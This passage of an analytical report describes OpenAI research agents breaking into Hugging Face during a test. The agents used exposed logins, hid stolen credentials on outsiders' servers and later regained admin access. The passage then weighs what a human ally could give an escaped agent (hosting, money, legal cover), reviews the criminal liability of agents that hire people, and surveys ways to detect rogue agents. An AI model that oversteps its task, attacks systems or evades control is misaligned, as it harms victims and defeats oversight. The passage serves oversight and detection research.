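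The attack faded without anyone at OpenAI intervening. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of its main coordinators, and METR doesn't know why so many stopped together. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in with its agents until 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. It stopped the test, told Hugging Face and made the news public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

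On 19 July, after the attack had ended, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. No person had kept this material for them. What an agent leaves behind can therefore help another agent after its own run has ended.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

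### What an outside ally could have supplied

People contributed to the break-in without meaning to. OpenAI's staff set impossible tasks, removed the safeguards and gave some agents far more computing than customers get. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to attack such systems more than a hundredfold. Outsiders had left logins exposed, and one had put an application online that required no login.

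| Resource | Where the agents got it | What an ally could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | OpenAI's test systems | Very little without the model's files |
| Money | They used exposed logins and free public services | Paid accounts, which victims couldn't cancel |
| Hosting | A stranger's storage account, another company's application and public pages on Hugging Face | A server whose owner wouldn't clear it |
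| Legal cover | None | A real name on the accounts and an innocent explanation for the traffic |

An ally would have helped the agents most by providing hosting. The agents kept tools and stolen credentials in the stranger's account from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI later had that material removed. They also worked from the unprotected application, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Both the stored material and the connection to the outside could have lasted much longer on an ally's server.

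But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers. An ally with a warehouse full of graphics processors could not have kept them going after the company shut the model down, unless someone had already copied its files out. With an open-weight model, the ally could download the files before the agent needed rescuing, so a weaker open model is easier to shelter than the much stronger one that attacked Hugging Face.

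Money would have mattered little over five days, but an escaped agent would need it to pay for its own processors month after month. Labour was plentiful because several hundred agents worked round the clock and divided the work among themselves. Some persuaded others to run the riskiest experiments, choosing agents that had little time left. A human volunteer could have added little, except where a job needed a body or a legal identity.

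The case doesn't show whether anyone would have offered the agents help. They used accounts and an application belonging to outsiders who had not offered them. The public learned only on 21 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible, when the company was already shutting them down, so sympathisers had no time or way to reach them. An agent that remained at large for months after its escape became known would be a much better test.

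Legal cover would have been the hardest thing for an ally to provide. An ally can rent a server in his own name and tell the hosting company that the traffic is a security exercise, which may delay a complaint. But he can't give the agent a right to run, because its owner and its victims both want it stopped, and he would take on much of the legal risk himself. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers during its response, but its incident report focuses on technical lessons and doesn't settle who is liable for the damage.

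### Agents that hire people, and who is liable

Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, published in April 2026, examines that problem in criminal law. Under English law, someone who encourages or assists a crime can be guilty as if they had committed it, provided they intended to help. Even slight encouragement is enough. Krook cites a judgment holding that replying "oh goody" to a man who announces a plan to kill would count.

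An AI system can produce words that encourage a crime, but the law doesn't treat it as a person or as having a guilty mind. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, told a chatbot on the app Replika that he intended to kill the Queen. It replied that his plan was "very wise". He was later caught in royal grounds with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he went ahead. The judge didn't decide whether the chatbot or the company behind it was to blame. The chatbot had no plan of its own, but the case is evidence that a program's words can help push a vulnerable person towards a serious crime.

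An agent that can pay has a further way of getting people to act. Krook describes three situations in which one might hire "taskers", people who do single jobs found through online platforms:

- A user gives the agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime to reach it.
- The user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what he intended.
- A user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents divide it among people who each see only a small part.

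A tasker who doesn't know that he is taking part in a crime is generally not guilty of it. The law normally blames whoever used him, but here a program used him. If the program's user didn't intend the crime either, nobody may be responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Krook would close it by making users and taskers liable for dangers that are common knowledge, even without intent. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, and would hold developers liable for serious public harm. He considers punishing the AI system itself impractical.

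The proposal works best for users who can be found. If the user is anonymous, the easiest person to prosecute is the tasker, who probably knew least. Strict liability might still make people refuse strange jobs, such as photographing the back entrance of a bank for a client who won't give a name. But it would be unfair to someone who delivers a sealed parcel, unless courts defined common knowledge narrowly.

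OpenAI was both the developer and the user in the Hugging Face case, so identifying a responsible company is easier than in most of Krook's examples. The agents had a lawful task and went beyond it, as in his first situation. Proving that anyone was reckless would depend on who knew what. Before the attack, staff had seen agents misuse the package store in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

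The best record of agents hiring people is still RentAHuman, where one agent asked for a cold Pepsi for its owner. Krook also found listings for taking photographs, attending a meeting, tasting food and assessing a high school in Haiti. Agents normally hire people on behalf of users, who have to give them a payment card or a login. The listings weren't for crimes and don't show that the jobs were completed, but they indicate that agents need people to be somewhere, use their senses and meet others in person.

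### Looking for agents and the people who help them

Bollinger and colleagues proposed in June 2026 to look for rogue agents with the methods that journalists and security analysts apply to public sources. They interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of trace, and would begin with three ways of looking:

- Collecting conversations with AI systems that users publish. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gathered over 183,000 transcripts this way and found 698 credible incidents of AI systems apparently scheming between October 2025 and March 2026.
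- Watching for unexpected connections between computers, especially traffic to the few cloud companies that run the strongest models.
- Comparing what an agent tells its operator with what it actually does.

The think tank counted 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, but some of the rise may come from more people using agents and posting about them. The specialists thought an agent's output was the most reliable sign, and suggested looking for agents that do far more than their job requires or apply great skill to a trivial aim. The Hugging Face attack fits both descriptions, since hundreds of agents broke into a company to find out how a test was marked.

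It also shows how late public evidence can arrive. OpenAI's own monitoring raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, but the public first heard of a break-in on 16 July, from the victim. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources alone aren't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They want independent monitors to have some access to the records of cloud companies and AI providers.

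A human helper would make an agent harder to detect. He could hide it on a private machine and, if it used a commercial model, pass identity checks and answer a suspicious company's questions. His working hours might also make the agent's activity look more human. Bollinger and colleagues already regard round-the-clock activity as a weak sign of an agent because it is easy to imitate.

But a helper also leaves traces, because he has to buy or rent graphics processors, pay for electricity and open new accounts when providers close old ones. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking at unusual bills and purchases of computing power. An account that is paid for but seems unused would be a better lead if a similar one appeared soon after a provider closed it.

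Such leads will also point to many innocent people. Suppose ten of a million unattended accounts belong to agents that someone is sheltering, and a test flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the others. It would flag 9 sheltered agents and about 10,000 ordinary customers. A second, independent test with the same error rates would leave about 8 sheltered agents and 100 ordinary customers, few enough for investigators to check by hand. In practice the tests would not be independent, because a forgetful owner also pays without logging in, so more ordinary customers would remain.

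A helper can also give the agent away. He may boast to friends, fall out with an accomplice or lose his nerve, and police can question him or offer him leniency. An employee with a grievance may have similarly exposed i-Soon.
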